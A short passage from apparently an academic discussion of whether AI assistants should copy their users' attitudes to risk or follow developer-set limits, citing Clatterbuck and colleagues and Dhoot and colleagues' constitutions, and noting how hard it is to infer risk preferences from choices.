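Clatterbuck and colleagues say an assistant can act as a proxy, which copies its user's attitude to risk, or as an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. Copying the user's attitude respects people's right to take chances with their own dinner or savings, but it is much harder to defend when other people bear the losses. A reckless user's assistant could also expose its developer to legal and moral blame. A sensible compromise is to follow the user's attitude when the risks fall mainly on the user, and to impose limits when they fall on others.

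This is compatible with CARA for the model's own resources. Under one statement in Dhoot and colleagues' constitutions, the model should be cautious only with its own resources and should follow a user's risk preferences when handling the user's. But the model has to find out what those preferences are. Nate and Kate would rank the restaurants identically, so it would have to learn their preferences from their choices between gambles. Even those choices are imperfect evidence, since Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's hypothetical choices don't predict their actual ones.
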